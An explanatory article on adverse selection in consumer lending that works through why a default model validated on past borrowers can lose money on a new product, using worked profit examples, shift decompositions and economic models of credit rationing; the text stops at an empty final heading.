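# Adverse selection in lending: why a model tested on past applicants can lose money on new ones

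## What does a default model predict, and when does a loan lose money?

Lenders make money when borrowers repay, so they try to predict who will. A default model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, based on what the lender has on record, such as income, existing debts, and past missed payments. Lenders build these models from loans they have already made. Even a well-tested model can predict poorly when the lender offers something new, such as a longer loan, a phone app, or approval for people it used to refuse, because the new offer may attract people who differ from past borrowers in ways the records do not show. Economists use the term adverse selection for the tendency of an offer to attract people who cost more to serve than they appear to, because they know or act on something the offerer cannot see.

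### From hearing of a loan to repaying it

Before a lender has any repayment to record, someone must hear of the loan, through an advertisement, a broker or a letter, and then apply for it. Of the US consumers whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed, 44% had applied for some kind of credit in the year to February 2026, according to *Credit Access Concerns Persist* (2026), a bulletin from AFSA, a trade body for consumer lenders. Others want a loan but don't apply because they expect a refusal. The same survey put these "discouraged" borrowers at 8% in October 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025). The people who apply for a particular product, on particular terms and through a particular channel, are its applicant pool. A lender with two products has two pools, even if it runs the same model on both.

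Next the lender approves or rejects the application, usually by comparing the model's score with a cut-off. The overall rejection rate in the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) was 16.1% in June 2026, down from 23.1% a year earlier. Either looser lending standards or stronger applicants could explain the fall.

Approval still does not make a loan, because the applicant can walk away. The share of approved applicants who accept is the take-up, and it can be very low. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a large US online lender and found that only 14.7% of approved applicants took the loan in 2021–2023. They add that lower-risk applicants often leave for better terms elsewhere, so the lender ends up with a riskier group than the one it approved. (They infer this from simulated returns. Nobody can observe how the people who walked away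 would have repaid.)

Finally, the borrower repays or defaults. Lenders define default differently, but a common definition for borrowers with good credit is a payment 90 days or more overdue. The definition also needs a time window. The FICO score, the best-known US credit score, ranks people by their chance of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. A lender can therefore wait a long time to learn whether its forecast was right.

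### Fitting the model and testing it

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, describes the usual procedure for building a model in *Scoring and Modeling*, part of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The modeller collects past accounts and sorts them into good and bad. The sample normally includes at least 1,000 of each, plus about 750 refused applicants whose outcomes the modeller has to guess. The modeller then narrows what may be hundreds of candidate characteristics to the few that best separate good accounts from bad, and works out how much weight to give each.

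Logistic regression is the traditional way to find the weights. It assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where p is the chance of default, the x's are the applicant's recorded characteristics, and fitting means choosing the b's that best match what past borrowers did. Suppose a recent missed payment carries a weight of 0.7. That roughly doubles the odds of default, so an applicant who would otherwise have a 5% chance now has about 9.5%. Newer methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, but they learn from the same kind of table: one row per past loan, with the outcome in the last column.

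A flexible enough model can fit quirks of its data that will never recur, so modellers fit it on some of the loans and test it on the rest. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data this way. It split each set into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using the other four to build the model. A harder test uses loans from a different period, which the OCC (2006), another US bank regulator, called an out-of-time sample in a workshop on credit models. In both tests, the loans went to people whom an earlier offer had attracted and an earlier policy had approved, so a model that passes may still predict poorly for new applicants.

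### The break-even default rate

Take one dollar lent for one year. Let p be the default rate, r the interest rate, L the share of principal that the lender loses when a borrower defaults, and c the cost of funding and running the loan. A share 1 − p of borrowers pay the interest, a share p cost the lender L, and every loan costs c whether it goes well or badly. The expected profit is

(1 − p)r − pL − c.

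Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in p gives r − c = p(r + L). The break-even default rate, at which interest income just covers credit losses and costs, is therefore

p* = (r − c) / (r + L).

With an interest rate of 12%, a loss of 60% of principal and costs of 6%, this comes to 0.06 / 0.72, or 8.3%.

With the same numbers, a borrower who repays a $1,000 loan pays $120 in interest, and the lender keeps $60 after $60 of costs. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses $600 of principal plus the same $60 of costs, for a total of $660. It takes the profit from eleven repaid loans to cover that loss, so the lender breaks even when one loan in twelve defaults, or 8.3%.

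A lender who expects 5% of borrowers to default expects to make only 2.4 cents per dollar lent, and each extra percentage point of default takes away 0.72 cents. The break-even default rate also changes a good deal with the inputs. It falls to 5.9% if the lender recovers almost nothing and L is 90%, and to 5.6% if costs rise to 8%. It rises to 17.5% if the lender charges 20% interest, but the formula assumes that p stays the same when r changes. Among real applicants, p may rise with r.

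Lenders can also apply the break-even rate to single applicants. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) states the rule in terms of odds: a lender should accept an applicant when the odds of repayment exceed the loss on a bad loan divided by the revenue on a good one. In the example above, with costs counted on both sides, that ratio is 660 / 60, or 11 to 1. An applicant right at the cut-off adds nothing to profit on average, so all the profit comes from safer applicants. A model that understates everyone's risk therefore hurts the lender in two ways. It overstates what the safe borrowers earn, and it lets in borrowers on whom the lender loses money on average.

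Real loans are more complicated than the one-year formula. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited had a default rate of 11.3% on three-year loans made in 2019, well above 8.3%. Those loans still returned between 7.7% and 9.1% a year across the main racial and gender groups, counting only the principal paid out and the repayments received, partly because they carried an average annual rate of 19.6%. The timing of default also matters, since a borrower who stops paying in the thirtieth month has already returned most of the money. *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures* (Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues, 2014) allows for this by defining L as the outstanding debt that the lender fails to recover, divided by the original principal. If a borrower defaults owing $400 of an original $1,000 and the lender recovers a quarter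 of that $400, L is 30%.

### Ranking accuracy and calibration

A default model can be good in two different senses. One is ranking accuracy, which is how well the model gives worse scores to people who default than to people who repay. The standard measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Credit models fall some way short of 1. The best method in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues averaged 0.764, and Coots and colleagues reached 0.665 when they rebuilt a risk model from the online lender's own data. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one.

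Calibration concerns level. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 5% chance of default, about 5% default.

The profit formula depends on the level of default rates, which barely affects the AUC. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans of $1,000 in each of three risk bands, on the terms above, and the default rate in each band is double the forecast.

| Risk band | Forecast default rate | Forecast profit per loan | Actual default rate | Actual profit per loan |
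|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | $45.60 | 4% | $31.20 |
| Middle | 5% | $24.00 | 10% | −$12.00 |
| High | 8% | $2.40 | 16% | −$55.20 |

All three bands looked worth approving, since each forecast was under 8.3%. The lender expected to make $72,000 but lost $36,000. The bands still rank in the same order, with low safer than middle and middle safer than high. The AUC is 0.640 if borrowers default at the forecast rates and 0.648 if they default at double those rates, so a lender watching only the AUC would have seen a slight improvement.

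Lenders still have reasons to care about how a model ranks applicants. The ranking determines a customer's rating class, which drives the interest rate and fees, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains. Errors in the level of the predictions are also easier to fix than errors in the ranking. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls ranking the hard part and calibration the fixable part. A lender that finds its default rates are twice the forecast can double every prediction, and the AUC does not change because doubling preserves the order. But this correction requires outcomes from the people the lender is now lending to, and for a new product those outcomes arrive only after it has made the loans.

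The OCC warned in 2006 that a model chosen for separating high risks from low ones may be poor at predicting how many borrowers will default. Twenty years later, Baesens and colleagues found this problem in TabPFN-3, a model trained in advance on large numbers of other tables. It ranked borrowers best of the models they tested but predicted too few defaults in all 14 sets of loan data, by 1.42 percentage points on average. Plain logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. On the loan terms above, an error of 1.42 points would cost the lender about one cent of the 2.4 cents it expected to earn per dollar lent. The FDIC manual gives an example of a larger gap to show why models need recalibration. An industry chart shows one bad account in 20 at a given score, but the lender's own customers at that score produce five in 20.

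How accurately a model must rank applicants depends on who applies. Tran and Nguyen took a lender that wants to approve 75% of applicants while keeping defaults among them to 4%, and calculated the ranking accuracy it would need, assuming bell-shaped score distributions. If 4% of all applicants would default, the lender doesn't need to rank them. If 10% would, it needs a Gini of 0.666, and if 20% would, 0.899. The model they built on a well-known set of German loans reached 0.602. The same model, at that accuracy, would be more than good enough for the first pool but fall far short for the last.

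### Adverse selection and what resembles it

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic account of adverse selection, using a market for used cars in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners keep any car better than 1. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price to 0.75 doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so none are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

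A borrower is in the position of the car's owner, selling a promise to repay whose quality the lender cannot fully inspect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, makes the same comparison. In Akerlof's own lending example, large city banks in India had prime rates of 6% to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50%. Despite the gap in rates, a middleman who borrowed in the city and lent in the village was apt to attract the "lemons" and lose money, because he did not know the villagers as the moneylender did. Akerlof also reported that cotton-ginning companies in Iran expected large losses from unpaid debts in their first years of lending, because they knew little about the local scene. His evidence was one conversation with a mill manager, but the companies'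 situation is very close to that of a lender entering a new market today.

This can happen even when borrowers aren't being cunning. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and credit score, but one has heard that their employer may close. That applicant may be keener to borrow now and more willing to accept a high rate. The model gives both applicants the same chance of default, so if an offer appeals mainly to the worried one, more of the people who accept it will default than the model predicts.

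Moral hazard is a change in a borrower's behaviour caused by the loan's terms. A borrower who could have managed $200 a month falls behind at $300, or takes a gamble with a large loan that they would not have taken with a small one. On gentler terms the same person would have repaid, whereas in adverse selection gentler terms would have led a different person to take the loan. Writers have not always distinguished the two, and Akerlof noted that "moral hazard" in its broader sense included adverse selection. Ordinary loan records are not enough to separate them, since either could cause a high default rate on an expensive loan. Experiments can separate them by varying the rate a lender advertises independently of the rate it finally charges.

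A recession raises defaults even when the borrowers and loan terms stay the same. People lose jobs and fall behind on loans they took out years earlier. The FDIC cautions that models fitted during strong growth may predict poorly in a recession, and that people short of money may pay secured debts before credit cards. A rough check is to compare the new product with the lender's older products over the same months. If defaults have risen as much on the older products, the economy is the more likely cause.

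In fraud, the applicant has used someone else's identity or invented an income, so the model has scored false information. Lenders run separate fraud scores to catch this. Fraud can be hard to separate from adverse selection, because a sales channel with weak checks attracts fraudsters just as a careless offer attracts bad risks. The first remedy for fraud is to verify what applicants have claimed, but verification helps much less when an applicant has reported income and debts accurately and has a problem that the application doesn't show.

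## How can a model pass its test and still lose money?

A test on past loans measures defaults among people who applied for the old product, got approval under the old rules and accepted the old terms. After a launch, the lender needs the same figure for people who go through those three steps with the new product. Write x for everything the lender records about a person, such as income, debts and credit score. The test estimates

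p₀(x) = the default rate among people with features x who ended up with the old loan,

but profit on the new product depends on

p₁(x) = the default rate among people with features x who end up with the new loan.

Calling both of these "the default rate at x" leaves out the rest of their definitions. The two rates would be equal if x contained everything that affects repayment, and the loan's terms and the economy did not change how people repay. Hand (2006) makes a similar point about samples in general in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, a critique of how researchers compare prediction methods. Selecting people by x alone does no harm if x covers every predictor of the outcome and the model has the right mathematical form, but Hand thought only "a brave person" would assert both. Credit records leave out much that affects repayment, such as a shaky job, savings at another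 bank or a relative who would help out.

### Two types of borrower with the same score

Suppose applicants with the same score come in two types. Steady applicants have a 3% chance of default. Strained applicants, who have used up their savings or expect to lose shifts at work, have a 20% chance. Nothing in the application or the credit file distinguishes them.

On the old product, 90% of the borrowers with this score are steady and 10% are strained, so the default rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%. The fitted model predicts 4.7%, and about 4.7% of the loans held back for testing also default, so its calibration looks excellent. With the loan terms from the break-even example, the lender earns about $26 per $1,000 lent.

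The new product attracts 60% steady and 40% strained borrowers. The default rate is now 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.8%, but the model still predicts 4.7%. The lender loses about $11 per $1,000, even though no score has changed and each person repays exactly as they would have repaid the old loan. On these terms, the lender loses money when strained borrowers exceed 31% of the total.

A jump from 10% to 40% means that the ratio of strained to steady borrowers rises sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. An increase this large is plausible because the effects of each stage multiply. If the new product doubles the ratio among people who apply, and also triples strained applicants' likelihood of accepting relative to steady ones, the ratio among borrowers rises sixfold. Take-up can be low, which leaves plenty of room for sorting at the last stage.

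Approval can also change the mix. A rule that uses only x treats steady and strained applicants alike. But a branch manager who met the applicants may have refused some strained ones on an unrecorded hunch, which would have lowered the old default rate. If the lender replaces the manager with an app that uses the same score, it will approve people the manager would have refused.

Borrowers can be strained without knowing it. *Price-Driven Adverse Selection in Consumer Lending* (Phillips and Raffard, 2011) gives another reason, besides private information, why people who look identical to a lender may differ. Some are worse at judging what they will be able to repay. They may accept an expensive loan more readily and default on it more often, even if they know nothing that the lender doesn't.

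### Splitting the rise in defaults

In the example above, the recorded data stayed the same and only the hidden mix changed. At a real launch both usually change. Let f₀(x) be the share of old borrowers with features x, and f₁(x) the share of new borrowers. The overall default rates are

D₀ = Σ f₀(x)p₀(x) and D₁ = Σ f₁(x)p₁(x).

Now consider a mixed quantity, Σ f₁(x)p₀(x), which is the default rate the lender would get if the new borrowers defaulted at the old rate for their features. Adding it to D₁ − D₀ and subtracting it again gives

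D₁ − D₀ = Σ (f₁ − f₀)p₀ + Σ f₁(p₁ − p₀).

The first sum is the effect of covariate shift, a change in the mix of recorded data x while the default rate at each x stays the same. The second sum is the effect of a change in hidden risk, the differences in default risk among people whose recorded data are the same. Here is the calculation for a lender with two score bands.

| Score band | Share of borrowers, old → new | Default rate, old → new | Covariate shift (points) | Hidden risk (points) |
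|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 70% → 50% | 3% → 6% | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Lower | 30% → 50% | 7% → 12% | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| All | 100% → 100% | 4.2% → 9.0% | +0.8 | +4.0 |

The lender can correct for covariate shift by reweighting. It counts each past loan in the higher band as 50/70 of a loan and each one in the lower band as 50/30, so that the old data have the new mix of scores. The reweighted forecast is a 5.0% default rate, at which the lender would earn $24 per $1,000 on the same terms as before. The new borrowers actually default at 9.0%, and the lender loses about $5 per $1,000. Reweighting accounts for 0.8 points of the 4.8-point rise in defaults. It cannot account for the other 4.0 because it only changes how much each past borrower counts, and those borrowers all defaulted or repaid under the old product.

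*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces this kind of split to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which two economists published separately in 1973. One trap is that the answer depends on the weights. If the lender values the change in mix at the new default rates instead of the old ones, covariate shift comes to 1.2 points and hidden risk to 3.6. The version above suits a lender better because the lender knows p₀ before launch.

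A lender can also lose money on one group of borrowers when average hidden risk has barely changed, because a rise in that group's risk can be offset by a fall in another's. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore proposes looking for subgroups above a set minimum size in which a model's performance has fallen a lot.

A more serious problem is that the hidden-risk sum includes anything that changes the default rate at a given x, such as moral hazard or a recession. Machine-learning researchers often call all such changes "concept shift". Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, give a sudden change in the economy or loan policy as a common cause. The sum measures adverse selection only if the lender has ruled out those other causes.

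Reweighting also requires past borrowers who resemble the new ones. Suppose a lender used to refuse everyone with a score under 620 and now accepts scores down to 580. It has no p₀ for people scoring from 580 to 619, so there is nothing to reweight. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separately count the errors on people whose features were rare or absent in the old data, and they recommend collecting outcomes from such people. If the default rate at a given x has changed, they suggest gathering new outcomes or finding additional features that explain the change.

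### How much of the rise can a lender see?

Phillips and Raffard analyzed a lender that changes only its price. Part of the resulting rise in defaults comes from a shift in borrowers' scores, which the lender can see as soon as people accept the loan. The rest comes from higher default rates at the same score, which the lender cannot see until enough loans have gone bad, and that can take six months or more. They proved that this second part is at least 1 − d of the total rise, where d is the default rate in the riskiest score band the lender serves. If 10% of loans in that band default, at least 90% of the rise does not show up in the scores.

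This can happen because most of the variation in who defaults lies within score bands. The default rates of two bands may differ by only a few percentage points, but each band contains people who will default and people who won't, and a price change can separate the future defaulters from the future repayers. The proof assumes that the difference in price sensitivity between these two groups is the same at every score.

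Other changes can show up mostly in the records. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, applied the same split to 721,767 mortgages that a large US bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, using a fitted model in place of score bands. Loans that came through independent brokers had delinquency rates 11 to 14 percentage points higher than loans the bank made directly. Recorded characteristics accounted for three quarters of that gap, and for about 90% or more of the gap between the bank's own loans and those from "correspondents", brokers with long-term and often exclusive ties to it. So the bank could have foreseen most of the extra risk in loans from outside channels from the applications.

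By contrast, low-documentation mortgages, for which the bank asked for less proof of income and assets, had delinquency rates 4.8 to 10.6 percentage points higher than fully documented loans from the same channel. Recorded characteristics explained at most 9% of the difference, so the bank would have learned almost nothing from reweighting. Borrowers with high credit scores and high stated incomes tended to choose low documentation, and Jiang and colleagues describe them as "good on paper". They estimate that fraud, in the form of false incomes, could account for about half of the gap among broker loans. They also could not rule out that the loan terms, or encouragement from brokers, made similar borrowers perform worse.

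### What a launch changes

The interest rate is the most obvious thing that can change the applicant pool, because a higher rate may drive away safer borrowers who have other options. But the pool can change even if the lender keeps the same rate and model.

In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment, so each order is in effect a small loan. Customers who ordered on a phone defaulted at a rate of 2.14%, against 0.74% for those who used a desktop computer. The rate was 1.11% for people who arrived through paid advertisements and 0.64% for those who came through links on sites such as price-comparison services. Credit scores were barely related to these traits, with associations between 0.01 and 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

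Suppose a shop with these default rates launches an app, and phone orders grow from 10% of its orders to half. Its default rate rises from 0.88% to 1.44%, while the average credit score hardly changes. This assumes that the app brings in more people like the existing phone customers. Desktop customers who switch to their phones are no riskier than before. If the shop records which device each customer uses, it can treat the change as covariate shift and reweight its old data to correct for it, provided that those data include some phone customers.

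Hand names marketing and advertising among the most important reasons why applicants change. Berg and colleagues suggest, for example, that advertisements following people from site to site may tempt them to buy things they cannot afford. A marketing team can run such a campaign without anyone changing the default model.

**Speed of approval.** The promise of money within minutes may appeal most to desperate people, but the evidence on speed mostly concerns other mechanisms. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied a Mexican online lender that paid out loans in batches a few times a day. Borrowers who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer and had a 21% lower default rate. They hadn't known about the batches and almost never withdrew, so the delay didn't change who borrowed. Burlando and colleagues think it changed how people used the money, perhaps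 because they had time to reconsider or talk to a spouse. That is closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection. Everyone in the study had responded to the same advertised speed, so the result doesn't show whom a faster offer would attract.

A quick approval can also mean that the lender checked less. In *Screening and Loan Origination Time*, Bedayo, Jiménez and colleagues (2020) found that Spanish business loans with shorter approval times defaulted more often, even after controlling for the firms' characteristics. They found the same pattern when they used the quicker decisions that banks make around Christmas. They attribute the higher default rate to weaker screening.

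**Loan size and term.** A larger loan may attract people who need more than they can borrow elsewhere. It also raises the monthly payment, so a simple comparison of large and small loans mixes adverse selection with moral hazard. *Screening on Loan Terms* (Hertzberg, Liberman and Paravisini, 2018) separates the two effects for loan length. In 2013 the online platform LendingClub, which already offered 36-month loans of $10,000 to $16,000, began to offer 60-month loans for the same amounts. The study compared people who took the 36-month loan before the change with those who took it afterward, using loans of slightly different sizes to allow for other trends. The borrowers looked alike on paper and had identical loans, so the terms could not explain any difference in default.

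After the longer loan was launched, the number of 36-month loans fell by 14.5%, and their default rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. If the loss of the borrowers who switched explains the whole fall in defaults, they would have defaulted at a rate 5.5 points above the average of 9.2%. The longer loan cost more, so these borrowers were apparently willing to pay for extra time, and Hertzberg and colleagues think they had private reasons to worry about their future income. The result also complicates comparing a new product with an older one, because the launch itself made the older product look better.

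**News that approval is easy.** Some people don't apply for loans because they expect to be refused. Many of these "discouraged" borrowers have poor scores, which the model will take into account. Others have acceptable scores but expect a refusal because of something only they know, such as debts to family or a failing business. When word spreads that a lender approves nearly everyone, these people have more reason to apply, while people who could always borrow anywhere have no new reason. The name "low-documentation mortgage" similarly suggested that approval was easy, and the industry's slang for these mortgages was "liar's loans".

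### Why a larger or later test doesn't help

A larger sample of past loans makes the estimate of p₀ more precise, but it doesn't estimate the default rate on new loans. With 1,000 past loans in the steady-and-strained example, a test would usually put the default rate between 3.4% and 6.0%. With 100,000 loans, the range narrows to between 4.6% and 4.8%. The lender is then much more confident in an estimate that is less than half the 9.8% default rate it will face on new loans.

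Testing the model on later loans of the old product is better, because borrower pools change over time even without a product launch. Hand followed 92,258 customers who took 24-month personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997, and found that a fixed prediction rule made more errors as time passed. Qian and colleagues point out that most public credit data sets used to lack dates, so researchers mixed loans from different periods and got overly optimistic results. Testing on later loans avoids this problem. But if the old product still draws nine steady borrowers for each strained one, its later loans will also default at 4.7%, and the model will pass again.

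Checking the new applicants' recorded data may not reveal adverse selection either. Qian and colleagues use adversarial validation, in which a second model is trained to predict from the recorded features whether a person belongs to the old data or the new. If it does no better than chance, the recorded mix has not changed. If it does much better, the lender can give more weight to the past loans that most resemble the new ones. This is a good way to find covariate shift without repayment data. In the steady-and-strained example, though, the second model could do no better than chance, and the default rate would still double.

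The lender lacks repayment data from people who took the new loan, and those data arrive slowly. In Hand's data, the bank would have had an unbiased sample of 5,000 customers only when it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer. According to a published comment on Hand's paper, much of a credit modeller's value lies in anticipating such shifts and designing models that are less sensitive to them. That may well be right, but the modeller is then relying on a judgement about the new borrowers that loans to the old ones can't confirm. The old loan data also omit people the lender refused, whose outcomes nobody recorded.

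### When the new pool is safer

A new offer can also attract a larger share of steady borrowers than the old one did. With 95% steady and 5% strained borrowers, the default rate falls to 3.85% and the profit rises to about $32 per $1,000. LendingClub's 36-month loans became safer in this way once people who wanted more time to repay had another option. A lender that moved from paid advertisements to price-comparison sites might see a similar improvement if its customers resembled those of the German furniture shop.

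An offer that sounds risky can turn out well. Online mortgage lenders in the US process applications faster than traditional ones, and *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) found that this did not lead to more defaults and found no evidence that these lenders target marginal borrowers. *How Is Technology Changing the Mortgage Market?*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports results for government-insured FHA loans, the riskiest part of the market, where borrowers often have low credit scores and usually put down less than 5%. Among borrowers with the same risk score and the same loan size relative to the home's value, default rates at the online lenders were 38% lower on loans to buy a home and 29% lower on refinancing. Better checking by the lenders or a difference in who chose to apply online might explain some of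 that gap. A model fitted only to traditional lenders' loans would have predicted too many defaults for these borrowers, and a lender relying on it might have turned away people who would have repaid.

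## Do higher interest rates attract riskier borrowers?

A lender that raises its interest rate to stop losses can lose more if the higher rate drives away safer borrowers. In the steady-and-strained example, the lender lost about $11 per $1,000 on the new pool at 12% interest. At 16%, the same 60/40 mix of steady and strained borrowers would earn it about $26 per $1,000. But some people who would take a loan at 12% will turn it down at 16%. If enough steady borrowers leave to make the mix 30/70, the default rate rises from 9.8% to 14.9% and the lender loses about $13 per $1,000, more than it lost at 12%.

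About seven in ten steady borrowers would have to leave for the mix to change that much if every strained borrower stayed. The lender breaks even at 16% if a little over half of the steady borrowers leave. So the rate increase may well work, depending on how many borrowers of each kind it drives away.

Adam Smith, quoted by Phillips and Raffard, argued in 1776 that if the law set the maximum interest rate very high, most of the money lent would go to "prodigals and projectors" (schemers), since sober people would not pay so much.

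### Why safe borrowers may leave first

The best-known formal argument is in Stiglitz and Weiss's *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981). They considered firms that borrow to fund projects. The bank can tell which projects have higher average returns, but among projects with the same average it can't tell which are riskier.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, every project costs $1,000, and its owner borrows the full amount without collateral. The safe project always returns $1,200. The risky project returns $1,500 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so it also averages $1,200. At 10% interest, the safe project's owner repays $1,100 and keeps $100. The risky project's owner keeps $400 if the project succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, for an expected profit of $320.

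The risky owner does better because of limited liability. If the loan isn't repaid, the lender can take only what the project produced plus any collateral, so a bad failure costs the owner no more than a mild one, and the lender bears the extra loss. The owner keeps all the profit from a big success after repaying the loan with the agreed interest.

The table shows what happens as the interest rate rises. It assumes that the lender starts with equal numbers of safe and risky owners, and that owners apply only when a successful project would cover the whole repayment. The last column is the lender's return before its own costs.

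| Interest rate | Safe owner's expected profit | Risky owner's expected profit | Who borrows | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $320 | Both | −1.0% |
| 20% | $0 | $240 | Both | 8.0% |
| 21% | $0 | $232 | Risky only | −3.2% |
| 35% | $0 | $120 | Risky only | 8.0% |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | Risky only | 20.0% |

Up to 20%, a higher rate earns the lender more from the same borrowers. At 21%, a safe owner would owe $1,210, but the project would return only $1,200. Every safe owner therefore stops borrowing, and the lender's return drops by 11 percentage points.

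Stiglitz and Weiss proved the general version. Let R be what the project returns, B the loan, r the interest rate and C the collateral. The borrower gets

the larger of R − (1 + r)B and −C,

and the bank gets

the smaller of (1 + r)B and R + C.

The borrower's losses are limited, and the bank can receive no more than the agreed repayment. So if R becomes more spread out around the same average, the borrower's expected payoff rises and the bank's falls. Therefore, at any given interest rate, only firms above a certain level of risk want to borrow. Raising the rate raises that level, so the safest remaining borrowers drop out first.

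When a bank raises its rate, it thus collects more from each borrower who repays but ends up with a worse set of borrowers. In the paper's famous diagram, the bank's return rises with the interest rate to a peak and then falls. A bank at the peak won't raise its rate even if more people want loans than it has money to lend. Instead, it turns away some applicants who look exactly like the ones it accepts and may be offering to pay more. Economists call this credit rationing.

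Stiglitz and Weiss also described how high rates affect the firms that still borrow. Because interest reduces the profit from a success, a firm may switch to a project that succeeds less often but pays more when it does. This is moral hazard, and it also makes high-interest loans default more often.

### Does the lender's return really peak?

The last row of the table doesn't fit the famous single-peaked curve. At 50% interest the lender earns 20%, far more than at the supposed peak. Textbooks had reproduced that curve for more than two decades when Arnold (2005), in *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*, proved that the mismatch is general. When firms cover a continuous range of risk, the bank's return may dip as the rate rises, but it is always highest at the highest rate anyone will pay. As long as some borrower still expects a profit, the bank is not yet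 collecting everything the projects earn.

Arnold and Riley (2009) conclude that rationing in this model requires at least two interest rates. Some applicants can't get a loan at the low rate, but everyone willing to pay the high rate gets one. A later comment under the same title argues that this conclusion depends on how banks compete, and that the original result can hold if banks have some monopoly power.

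The dip matters to a lender pricing a new product whether or not the curve eventually recovers. The steady-and-strained example also has a dip. If only strained borrowers remain, the lender breaks even again at 22.5%, provided they are still willing to borrow and the larger payments don't push more of them into default. A lender that raises its rate from 12% to 16% may see only that its losses have grown, with no way of knowing how much higher the rate would have to be to break even.

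In Phillips and Raffard's model of consumer loans, no interest rate is profitable if the people who will repay are sufficiently more price-sensitive than the people who will default. They also show that if a lender assumes that its interest rate doesn't affect its default rate, it will never charge less than the most profitable interest rate and will usually charge more. This is true even if the lender keeps updating its default rate from experience, as long as it assumes each time that the next change in interest rate won't affect defaults.

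### When higher rates drive away the bad risks

Stiglitz and Weiss assumed that all projects have the same average return. De Meza and Webb (1987), in *Too much investment*, made different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose every successful project returns $1,500, but a strong project succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 70%, and each owner gives up $210 in wages to run the project. At 20% interest on a $1,000 loan, a success leaves the owner $300, so the strong owner expects $270 and the weak owner $210. At 21%, the weak owner expects only $203 and takes the job instead.

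This time, raising the interest rate improves the pool of borrowers. With equal numbers of strong and weak owners, the lender loses 4% at a rate of 20%. At 21%, only the strong owners borrow, and the lender earns 8.9%.

The model also implies that lenders finance too many projects rather than too few. The weak project returns $1,050 on average but uses $1,000 of capital and $210 of work, a loss of $160. Its owner goes ahead at low interest rates because the lender bears most of the cost of failure. De Meza and Webb therefore conclude that pushing the interest rate above its free-market level would help.

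Neither model fits people borrowing to repair a car or cover the rent very well, since they have no project with an average return to calculate. Phillips and Raffard give a condition that applies to them too. A higher rate worsens the pool exactly when the people who will repay are more sensitive to the rate than the people who will default. That is plausible if those who will repay can get a cheaper loan elsewhere or do without. But *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) shows that a higher rate can leave a safer pool if defaulting hurts a borrower more than repaying would. Only data can therefore show the direction of the effect.

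### Credit card offers at random rates

Ordinary loan records are poor evidence on this question, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. High-rate loans would default more often even if nobody ever turned down a loan because of its rate. Researchers need similar people to receive different rates by chance.

In 1999 the economist Lawrence Ausubel analysed experiments by a major US credit card issuer. *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry*, a teaching case from the Kellogg School of Management, describes the results. In a typical experiment, the issuer used credit records to choose hundreds of thousands of people and mailed them offers on different terms. Those who responded to offers with higher interest rates had significantly worse risk profiles than those who responded to offers with lower ones. Over the next 27 months,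 they also had significantly higher rates of delinquency and bankruptcy.

*The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu, 2010) reports the same pattern in several large randomised trials of preapproved card offers by another large financial institution. The worse offers attracted people with poorer credit records, whose credit quality then deteriorated more. They were more likely to default even after the researchers controlled for recorded risk, demographics and economic shocks.

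The poorer credit records are clear evidence of selection, because people had those records before they used the card. The extra defaults among people with similar records are harder to interpret. People who accepted a card at a high rate usually had to pay that rate, so moral hazard could explain part of the difference.

Another complication is that card offers can have a low introductory, or "teaser", rate that expires after some months. According to *Do Consumers Choose the Right Credit Contracts?*, Ausubel concluded that consumers were overly sensitive to teaser rates. The rate that attracts borrowers may therefore not be the one that determines what they pay.

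### Separating selection from moral hazard

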